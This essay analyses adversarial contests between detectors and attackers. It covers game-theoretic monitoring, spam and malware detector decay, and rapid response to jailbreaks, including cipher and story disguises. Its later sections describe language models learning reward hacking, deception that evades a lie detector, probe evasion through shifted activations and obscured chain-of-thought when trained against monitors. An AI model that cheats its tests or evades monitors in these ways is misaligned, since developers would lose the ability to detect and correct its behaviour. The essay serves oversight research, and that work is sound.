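Game theory treats the attacker as a player with aims, where performative prediction has only a reaction. In 2003 McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, studied a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places sensors to spot it. Their "double oracle" algorithm finds the best strategy for both sides without listing every route and every sensor position. It closely resembles hard-example mining by two players at once:

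1. Give each side a short list of moves, which may contain just one.
2. Work out the best strategy for each side using only the moves on the lists. This is usually a mixture, in which a player picks among several moves at random with set probabilities.
3. For each side, find the best reply to the other's mixture out of all possible moves, and add it to the list.
4. Stop if neither reply is new. Otherwise return to step 2.

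Suppose an attacker can disguise a request as a cipher or as a story, and a developer chooses between two detectors. The cipher detector misses 10% of ciphers and 50% of stories, and the story detector misses 50% of ciphers and 10% of stories. If each side responds only to the other's latest move, they repeat the same four moves. The developer uses the cipher detector, the attacker switches to stories, the developer switches to the story detector, and the attacker goes back to ciphers.

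The double oracle algorithm avoids this cycle by keeping old moves on each side's list. The developer starts with the cipher detector and the attacker with ciphers. The attacker's best reply is a story, so the attacker adds it to the list, and the developer then adds the story detector. With all four moves listed, each side chooses between its two options by tossing a coin, and 30% of attacks get through. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

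The algorithm always reaches the equilibrium. Every round before the last adds at least one move, and the number of possible moves is finite, so the additions must end. When they do, each side's best reply is already on its list, and step 2 has taken it into account. The best replies in each round also put bounds on the equilibrium. In the first round, the developer's best reply lets 10% of attacks through and the attacker's best reply gets 50% through, so the equilibrium must lie between 10% and 50%.

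In the worst case, the lists grow until they include every move. They stayed much shorter in the tests by McMahan and colleagues, which took 14 to 47 rounds, the most being for a map with 328 possible sensor placements. The robot never had to consider routes that went very far out of its way. Developers of monitors have to hope that most disguises are similarly useless.

At equilibrium, the developer in the example can publish the detectors and the odds of using each, and the attacker still won't get more than 30% of attacks through on average. But 30% is far too high for a dangerous subject, especially if the attacker can keep trying. The developer can lower the rate only by adding a better move. A combined detector that missed 15% of attacks in either disguise would be the best reply to the attacker's coin toss, and would lower the equilibrium rate to 15%. A third disguise that both detectors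 missed would raise it again.

The guarantee also depends on finding the best reply every time. McMahan and colleagues could compute the robot's best route exactly, but a red team that finds no new jailbreak may have missed one. The example also counts only missed attacks, so its ideal detector would flag everything. A realistic version would have to limit false alarms too.

### Spam filters that went in circles

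Spam filtering was one of the first contests of this kind that researchers studied as a game. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. The filter was naive Bayes, a standard method at the time, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. It missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly flagged two legitimate ones.

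A simulated spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked could add up to 20 words to each message, and all 481 messages got through. A new filter included a model of the spammer, which it used to check whether an innocent-looking message might be altered spam. It missed 93 messages, one fewer than the original filter had missed before the attack, and flagged no legitimate mail. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the original filter missed 408 messages and the new one 164.

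So the defender recovered completely from one trick and partly from the other. But it had a large advantage, because it knew the spammer's method and how much each change cost, and the spammer assumed that the filter hadn't changed.

The spammer had an advantage too, because he knew the filter's exact weights. This was less artificial than it sounds, because Lowd and Meek showed in *Adversarial Learning* that an attacker can efficiently learn enough about this type of filter, which adds up a weighted score, to construct attacks on it.

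When Dalvi and colleagues ran the contest for many rounds, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Spammers padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail, and the filter learned to associate those words with spam. When spammers then dropped the words, the filter lost the association, and the words became useful to spammers again. Each round's spammer worked from a model trained only on that round's mail, so the experiment closely resembles the case where attacker and developer respond only to each other's latest move. Keeping messages from earlier rounds might well have dampened the swings, but Dalvi and colleagues did not try it.

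Retraining also costs money, because people have to label new examples. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that detects when its performance may be declining and retrains itself without new human labels. On real blog data, it needed far fewer retrainings than a fixed schedule. These experiments are small and old, and they don't measure how much spam gets past a large mail provider today. They do show that a defender can repeatedly recover lost performance but has to keep retraining.

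### How fast malware detectors decay

Malware, or malicious software, provides better measurements because researchers have large collections of programs labeled by date. They can train a detector on one year's programs and test it on programs from later years. Many early studies mixed the years before splitting the programs into training and test sets, so their detectors were trained on some programs newer than the ones they were tested on.

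*TESSERACT* (2018) measured how much this inflated the F1 scores of three detectors of malicious Android apps. The detectors' developers had published scores of up to 0.99. After training on apps from 2014, the detectors averaged 0.58, 0.32 and 0.64 over the next two years. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), tested two detectors on apps from the four years after training. One of them, Drebin, which reads an app's code and its list of permissions without running it, scored 0.85 with the years mixed together, but 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth.

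Drebin failed mostly by missing malware. Over the four years, its precision averaged 0.75 and its recall only 0.39. Precision held steady for the first two years, so a company that judged the detector by its false alarms would have noticed little wrong in that time. Training on a set that was 95% malware raised average recall to 0.75, but it also raised the number of harmless apps flagged from 3,201 to 48,891, so making the detector more suspicious was no substitute for updating it.

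Retraining helped a great deal, even with few new labels. Each month, the researchers had the detector pick out the apps it was least certain about, added their correct labels, and retrained it:

| Share of apps labelled each month | Apps labelled over four years | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 |

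Labelling only the 1% of apps the detector was least certain about gave nearly half the improvement that labelling every app would have given. This method closely resembles hard negative mining, since the least certain apps score near the boundary, inside the margin that Felzenszwalb and colleagues used to define hard examples. However, it doesn't select malicious apps for labelling if the detector confidently classifies them as harmless.

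The 1% row is also about what a real company could check by hand. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store and that an average company can manually check about 80 samples a day, which would be 0.8% of 10,000.

Newer work mostly confirms the decay. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) assembled 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Detectors that used code and permissions had F1 scores of around 90% when trained and tested on apps from the same period, around 40% on apps from somewhat later, and between 28% and 36% on apps from later still. The results varied greatly from one test period to another.

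Those figures may exaggerate how much the detectors forgot. For one detector that Kamol and colleagues tested, F1 fell from 92% to 36% over the longest gap, but the chance that it scored a random malicious app higher than a random harmless one fell only from 98% to 84%. The detector could still rank apps fairly well, so part of the fall in F1 may have come from a threshold that no longer suited the data, or from a change in how common malware was. Resetting a threshold takes much less work than collecting new attacks, but it still requires some recent labelled data.

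Some detectors last longer. *MalFlows* (2025) recommends retraining after about four years, and found that Drebin and three other detectors fell below 0.9 only after five years. This is hard to reconcile with Drebin's steep fall in *TESSERACT*, but the make-up of the data can change such results greatly. In *TESSERACT*'s tests on later apps, Drebin scored 0.47 when 10% of the training and test apps were malicious and 0.80 when 90% were. Detectors for Windows programs and PDF files also decayed much less than those for Android apps, possibly because Windows and the PDF format change more slowly.

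Some of the decay is also not a response to detectors. Malware writers add features as well as disguises, and harmless apps change too, although *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) says that changes in harmless apps typically have little effect on a detector. The malware record therefore measures how quickly a detector goes out of date without updates, whatever the cause. It can't be used to estimate the sensitivity *e* in the convergence theorem, because that would require comparing how malware writers respond to different detectors.

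General knowledge seems to slow the decay. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that runs each app and judges its behaviour, without any training on labelled malware for the task. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a conventional detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.5% to 61.5%. This is encouraging for monitors built on language models, but the agents' recall had dropped to about 77% by 2021 because some malware did nothing harmful while the agents ran it. If the models behind the agents were trained on text written after 2021, that text may have described the malware in the test.

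Developers may not need to retrain constantly. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers that were never updated with ones retrained on a schedule and ones retrained only when the incoming data looked different. One warning sign, a change in the proportion of unusual programs, can be measured without labels. Retraining in response to such warnings was nearly as accurate as retraining on a schedule and required fewer new models. The method is better suited to detecting a broad change in malware than a careful attacker, whose few messages look like everyone else's and would hardly change the overall statistics.

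An updated detector can also miss attacks that its predecessor caught, even if it does better overall. *Regression-aware Continual Learning* describes this problem in malware detection, and its method reduced such misses by up to half. Attackers can exploit them by trying old methods again, as the simulated spammers did with their padding.

### Repairing a defence from one example

Monthly updates would be slow for a chatbot, because a jailbreak can spread in hours. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed accepting that some jailbreaks will succeed and focusing on blocking others of the same kind soon after the first is discovered.

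Peng and colleagues tested the idea with six kinds of jailbreak, including requests in cipher, requests nested inside another task, and conversations that led a model step by step towards a harmful answer. They gave the defence between one and a few successful examples of each kind. In a step they call "proliferation", a language model wrote imitations of each example that asked for other harmful things, with 1,000 attempts per kind of jailbreak. They then retrained the guard model Llama Guard 2 on these imitations and ordinary harmless questions.

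With one example of each kind of attack, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher, by a factor of more than 15. Much of the reduction came from training on imitations of each example. Across both sorts of attack, about 12% succeeded when the classifier trained on copies of the single example, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of imitations.

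Another repair, which took fewer resources, used a language model to write text patterns for a filter to match. It also worked well on attacks of the same kinds but much less well on the altered versions. In other tests of new attacks, classifiers also did worse when a disguise changed the wording.

Retraining the classifier barely increased refusals of harmless questions. Peng and colleagues caution that this may be partly because they trained it on questions from WildChat and measured refusals on WildChat too. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the retrained classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks to evade it.

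Anthropic's repair of Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier was a real case of rapid response. The company had suspended the model during the repair, which limited the harm, but it could hardly do that for every new jailbreak.

### What decides the contest

Four quantities matter most: what a new attack costs, how long the developer takes to detect it, how long the repair takes, and how much harm the attack does in between. Suppose attackers need *A* days to find a working attack, and the developer needs *D* days to detect it and *R* days to repair the monitor. If attackers start looking again only after each repair, they have a working attack for this share of the time:

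(*D* + *R*) / (*A* + *D* + *R*).

| Days to find an attack | Days to detect it | Days to repair | Share of time with a working attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 50 | 20 | 2 | 31% |
| 50 | 3 | 2 | 9% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why faster retraining may achieve very little. If an attack goes unnoticed for 20 days, even an instant repair hardly helps. Attackers who look for the next attack while still using the current one do better than in the table, and could always have a working attack if they find attacks faster than the developer blocks them.

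Mining most clearly affects **the effort a new attack takes**. Redwood's retraining doubled the time it took people to fool its classifier, and red-teamers needed tens of hours to find a serious weakness in Anthropic's. But automated attacks can reduce that effort again, and so can a monitor that reveals which attempts it blocked. A disguise can also reduce what the attacker gains. The simulated spammers stopped at 20 extra words because adding more would have lost them more than the message was worth.

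Someone or something other than the monitor has to detect a successful attack, because the monitor has already let it through. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise harmful answers afterwards. They suggest rewarding people who report jailbreaks, and hope that most people who discover one will be well-meaning. An attacker who uses a method rarely and tells nobody could keep it for a long time. Even a fault that nobody is hiding can last. For example, Anthropic's filters were off on its contractors' platforms for eleven months.

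Repair has improved the most, because a language model can turn one jailbreak into hundreds of training examples that people would otherwise have to write. Testing whether the retrained monitor raises new false alarms or misses attacks it used to catch takes longer, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

For attackers who want money, the quantities combine into a simple condition. An attack is worth developing only if

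gain per day × (*D* + *R*) > cost of the attack.

Suppose a scam earns $200 a day and a new disguise costs $2,000 to find. A disguise that works for 22 days brings in $4,400, so the scammer will keep going, but one that works for five days brings in only $1,000. The developer can therefore win by stopping each disguise before it earns enough to fund the next, even if scammers can still find ways to fool the monitor.

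This reasoning fails if the attacker doesn't care about the expense or if the harm doesn't build up gradually. As with Greenblatt's plan, much depends on how many answers a bioweapon project would need. If a few were enough, the attacker would have them before anyone had an example to train on.

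## What happens when the monitored model is trained against its monitor?

A scammer gives up on a disguise that costs more than it earns, but a model in training has no such limit because the developer pays for every attempt. A failed attempt only gets a low score, whereas a scammer who is caught can lose their account. The model doesn't need to be trying to evade the monitor, because training rewards any cheating that the monitor doesn't flag.

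A model that produces enough answers during training will occasionally cheat in a way its monitor misses, even if the chance per answer is small. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model for up to 400 steps with 256 answers per step, or about 102,000 answers. If one answer in 10,000 cheated in a way the monitor missed, a run of that length would contain about ten, and training would reinforce each one. If the rate were one in a million, only about 10% of runs of that length would contain even one.

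### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a model that writes code can behave in three ways. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, because some problems are too hard, and the monitor flags it 2% of the time. Open cheating, such as deleting the tests, earns 1.0, and the monitor flags it 90% of the time. Hidden cheating takes a little more trouble and earns 0.95, but the monitor flags it only 10% of the time. If each flag costs a penalty *L*, the average scores are

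honest work: 0.6 − 0.02*L*

open cheating: 1.0 − 0.9*L*

hidden cheating: 0.95 − 0.1*L*.

Open cheating scores best when *L* is below 0.0625, hidden cheating scores best between 0.0625 and 4.375, and honest work scores best above 4.375. If the monitor caught hidden cheating 50% of the time, hidden cheating would score best only between about 0.13 and 0.73.

| Penalty per flag | Honest work | Open cheating | Hidden cheating, flagged 10% | Hidden cheating, flagged 50% |
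|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −3.50 | 0.45 | −1.55 |

A developer who knew only about open cheating would expect a penalty of 0.5 to be enough. As the model moved from open to hidden cheating, the monitor would go from flagging 90% of its answers to flagging 10%, which the developer could easily mistake for success.

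The upper end of the range is the extra reward for hidden cheating divided by the difference between its flag rate and that of honest work, or 0.35/0.08. If the monitor flagged hidden cheating no more often than honest work, no penalty would be large enough. A very large penalty would also make avoiding flags matter far more than writing good code. At *L* = 5, one false alarm cancels the reward from more than eight pieces of honest work. Easier problems would help by raising the reward for honest work. If that reward were 0.8, the upper end would fall from about 4.4 to 1.9.

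These sums show which behaviour scores best, but training may never find it.

### Lie detectors that produced honesty or better lies

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested what determines whether training finds the hidden option. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example gives an AI assistant background facts, a user's question, and two possible answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is no. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it, which avoids the problem of loosely defined labels for misbehaviour.

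The lie detector was a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 5% of the examples with their true labels. Cundy and Gleave then simulated human raters choosing between the two answers in each remaining example. The raters valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie that the detector missed at 2, and a lie that it caught at −1. They therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. By the paper's formula, they preferred a detected lie to the truth about 12% of the time, although its text gives the figure as 5%.

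If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*.

When *t* is above one third, the expected reward for lying is less than the 1 for telling the truth. A detector that catches 57% of lies should therefore be good enough, unless the model learns which lies the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model only on the fixed pairs of answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) lets the model explore by having it write eight answers of its own to each question. A second model, trained to predict the raters' choices, scores these answers, and GRPO favours the ones that score above the group's average.

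These are the results for three of the trained models, with GPT-4o judging 100 answers from each:

| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Trained model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original model lied 22% of the time. With GRPO, the rate jumped to more than 85% when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and the detector used in training missed almost all of those lies. Lying indiscriminately would have earned a reward of only 0.29 against a detector that caught 57% of lies, so the model must have found the kind of lie the detector missed. With DPO, the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracy.

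Regularisation, which holds a model close to an earlier version of itself, also mattered. GRPO maximises

reward − *β* × (distance from the reference model),

where the distance, known as the KL divergence, measures how differently the two models would answer. The reference model here was mostly honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a high *β* brought lying down towards zero, while a *β* below 0.05 produced about 90% undetected lies. At the lowest setting, every answer followed the same template, which opened with a remark about responding with caution. One disguise now worked for nearly every question, much as a universal jailbreak does. With a detector that caught about 91% of lies, *β* made much less difference.

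The detector caught about 68% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%, but catching more than 99% required a rate above 10%. In the main experiments, an expert reviewed every flag, so a false alarm only took up the expert's time. In a version without this review, honest answers that set off the detector lost reward. Early results from that version showed lying becoming more common again when the detector caught more than 90% of lies, perhaps because the false alarms revealed more about how it worked.

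Cundy and Gleave recommend detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, training methods with little exploration, strong regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. A 90% detection rate may not remain high enough. When they gave the scoring model better information about which lies the detector had caught, the detector had to be more accurate to keep the trained model honest. They also expect larger models to learn a detector's weaknesses from fewer examples, but experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend.

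### Follow-ups in 2026

The lie detector always read the activations of the original model, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its text. Wong and colleagues let the monitor read the activations of the model being trained, as a company probably would. Their model, Qwen3-4B, solved programming problems and could cheat by rewriting the function that ran the tests. It learned to cheat without being prompted to in all ten unmonitored runs.

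The researchers penalised answers flagged by a probe or by a much larger language model acting as a judge, but most runs still ended in cheating. Against the probe, the model first found cheats that the probe already missed. After cheating had become common, the model's activations shifted so that the same text scored lower on the probe than it would have in the original model. The penalty alone was enough to cause this shift, even though training gave the model no direct information about how the probe worked.

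When the model was trained against the judge, 29% of its cheating answers included a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% without a monitor. The share that included printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they probably account for a small part of the evasion.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors whose only errors were random, to separate accuracy from resistance to evasion. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. Against the 90% version, cheating would earn 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the model could not improve its odds of avoiding a flag. Real monitors make systematic errors, which a model can learn. This fits the lie-detector result, where a 57% detector would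 have sufficed if its misses had been random.

Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but came with larger shifts in the activations. In the harshest setting, where penalties rose with the probe's score and had double weight, 40% of runs ended up giving only wrong answers. Discarding flagged answers from training instead of penalising them prevented the shift completely. It didn't prevent cheating that the probe already missed, and it brought no benefit with judges. In the worked example, a hidden cheat that got past such a screen would still earn 0.95, compared with 0.6 for honest work.

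Other changes helped more. When the problems were easier, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating. More capable judges kept more of their accuracy during training, even though all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. Wong and colleagues then tried easier problems, lower thresholds and a better judge on two other tasks. In medical chat, the model no longer learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses about their illness. In writing biographies, the better judge cut the rate of invented facts by 86%, while the original judge had not reduced it at all. An improved probe, which had caught 68% of the bad cases in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the run, cut the rate by only 9%.

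Two other projects got better results with probes, and both used a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text the trained model writes, and the probe reads the copy's activations, so the trained model can't lower the probe's score by changing its own internal representations.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) used such probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for correcting or withdrawing false claims. The full system, which also picked the best of 32 attempted corrections, produced 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 percentage points of that came from the model making fewer errors in the first place. The researchers saw no sign that the model had learned to fool the probes, though they say more training might change this. Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the data for the probes and graded the final results, so the evaluation could have missed any mistakes the probes had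 learned from its labels.

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, used a frozen probe to withhold reward from reasoning that continued after the model could already give the right answer. On a set of programming problems, the share of answers with such padding fell from 26.7% to 7.6%, as measured by the probe. GPT-4.1, without access to the probe's scores, rated 73% of the new answers free of padding, up from 49%. A second judge, comparing answers in pairs, rated the original model's answer as more padded only 57% of the time, so the probe may have exaggerated the gain. This was also an easy case, because padding doesn't raise a model's reward, whereas cheating on tests and telling pleasing lies do.

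### Should developers train on a monitor's signal?

OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalising a model for reasoning that a monitor flags can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) argues that developers should therefore train only on a model's final output, and never on its reasoning or on anything they use to inspect how it produced that output, because training on those signals would destroy them when they were most needed. This rule still allows training against judges that read only the output, like the one that Qwen3-4B learned to fool. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objects to that as well, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

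Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, replies that all training puts pressure on some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that experiments are needed to find out whether a particular measure still works under that pressure. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and also worked on the Qwen3-4B study, doesn't claim that companies should start using model internals in training now. On this view, a monitor has the best chance of working when the model can learn an honest way to do well, because evasion then only has to be harder to learn than honesty.

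Bronson Schoen answered in a comment that it is crucial to have a detector that training hasn't touched. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. After training on the activations, there may be nothing left to check. Nanda responded that activations support many different tools, and breaking one kind of probe doesn't necessarily break the rest.

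*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises Matt MacDermott's numerical argument for keeping a monitor out of training. Suppose 90% of a company's training methods produce misaligned models, and a test passes 90% of aligned models but only 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, nine aligned and nine misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the company instead trains every model to pass, and evading the test is easy, all 100 pass and the chance stays at 10%.

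With the same numbers, holding the test back improves the odds of alignment ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. To do better, training on the test would have to improve the odds by more than that, and the lie-detector study shows that training on a good detector can make a model more honest. Avoiding waste could also justify training on the test, since holding it back means the company has to discard the 82 of 100 models that fail.

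A company with two tests could train on one and keep the other out of training, as *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours. This works only if a model that learns to fool the first test doesn't also fool the second. Wong and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges that weren't. The margins of error are wide, and stronger judges might have lost less accuracy, but a second language model is evidently a poor independent check on the first. A check that works differently, such as a person running the code, should share fewer of the first model's weaknesses.

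Companies have most wanted to keep one check, the model's written reasoning or chain of thought (CoT), separate from training, but this is hard to do. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview accidentally exposed its reasoning to the training signal. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that even without such accidents, training against a monitor that sees only the output can make the reasoning less revealing. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The researchers propose two remedies that reduce the problem.

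OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that reasoning will become a weaker check as models improve, partly because they can do more without writing it down. Lost monitorability may be partly recoverable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that uses no monitor and rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer. This stage made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had been deliberately degraded, including one trained against a monitor.

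The evidence so far favours allowing training against a monitor under certain conditions over banning it outright, but those conditions are demanding. In the successful experiments, the detector was very accurate, the model had little room to explore, or the bad behaviour brought no reward. Researchers also had known answers they could use to check whether the model had lied or cheated. A company that trains a model to stop scheming has no such answers, and it would be relying on held-out monitors whose independence it can't easily test.

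### Where mining fits

A developer who stops training the model, collects the cases where it got past the monitor, and retrains the monitor on them is doing ordinary hard-example mining, because the model stays fixed, as the photographs did. If the developer then alternates between training the model against the new monitor and retraining the monitor, each adapts to the other, and the earlier results on repeated retraining apply.

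Wong and colleagues trained a probe on answers from three unmonitored runs in which the model had learned to cheat. They then repeated the runs with the problems in the same order and penalised whatever the probe flagged. This is about as close as reinforcement learning comes to hard negative mining, in which a retrained detector searches the same photographs again. In the repeated runs, the model never learned to cheat, and its activations didn't shift.

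In seven more runs with the problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the model's activations shifted about as much as they had with a probe trained on unrelated data. Mining had made the monitor much more effective, but the model still learned to evade it, which a developer would not have noticed from the rate of cheating alone.

Nanda is particularly wary of retraining a probe every 100 steps or so while the model is still learning. This would probably suppress the bad behaviour better than a frozen probe, but each new probe would push the model to move the information somewhere else, until perhaps no probe could find it. After training against a frozen probe, the developer can probably still train a new one that finds the information. Nobody has settled this by experiment, and one commenter on Nanda's post saw no reason why a model that had moved the information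 once should eventually make it unreadable.

Mining also helps less if the model has other ways to cheat. In the worked example, suppose mining raises the detection of hidden cheating from 10% to 50%, but a second hidden method earns 0.9 and the monitor flags it 10% of the time. The second method then scores best for any penalty between about 0.13 and 3.75, so the developer is hardly better off. The monitor has to catch most of the methods that training is likely to find, including ones no model has used yet.

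Held-out monitors can find missed cases, but using them this way gradually makes them less useful. Once their catches are added to the training data of the monitor that sets the penalties, the model is also under pressure to avoid what they detect. Even fixing a training task because a monitor exposed a loophole applies a little of this pressure, since the remaining loopholes are the ones the monitor doesn't detect. OpenAI raised that possibility in 2025 but had found no evidence of the effect.
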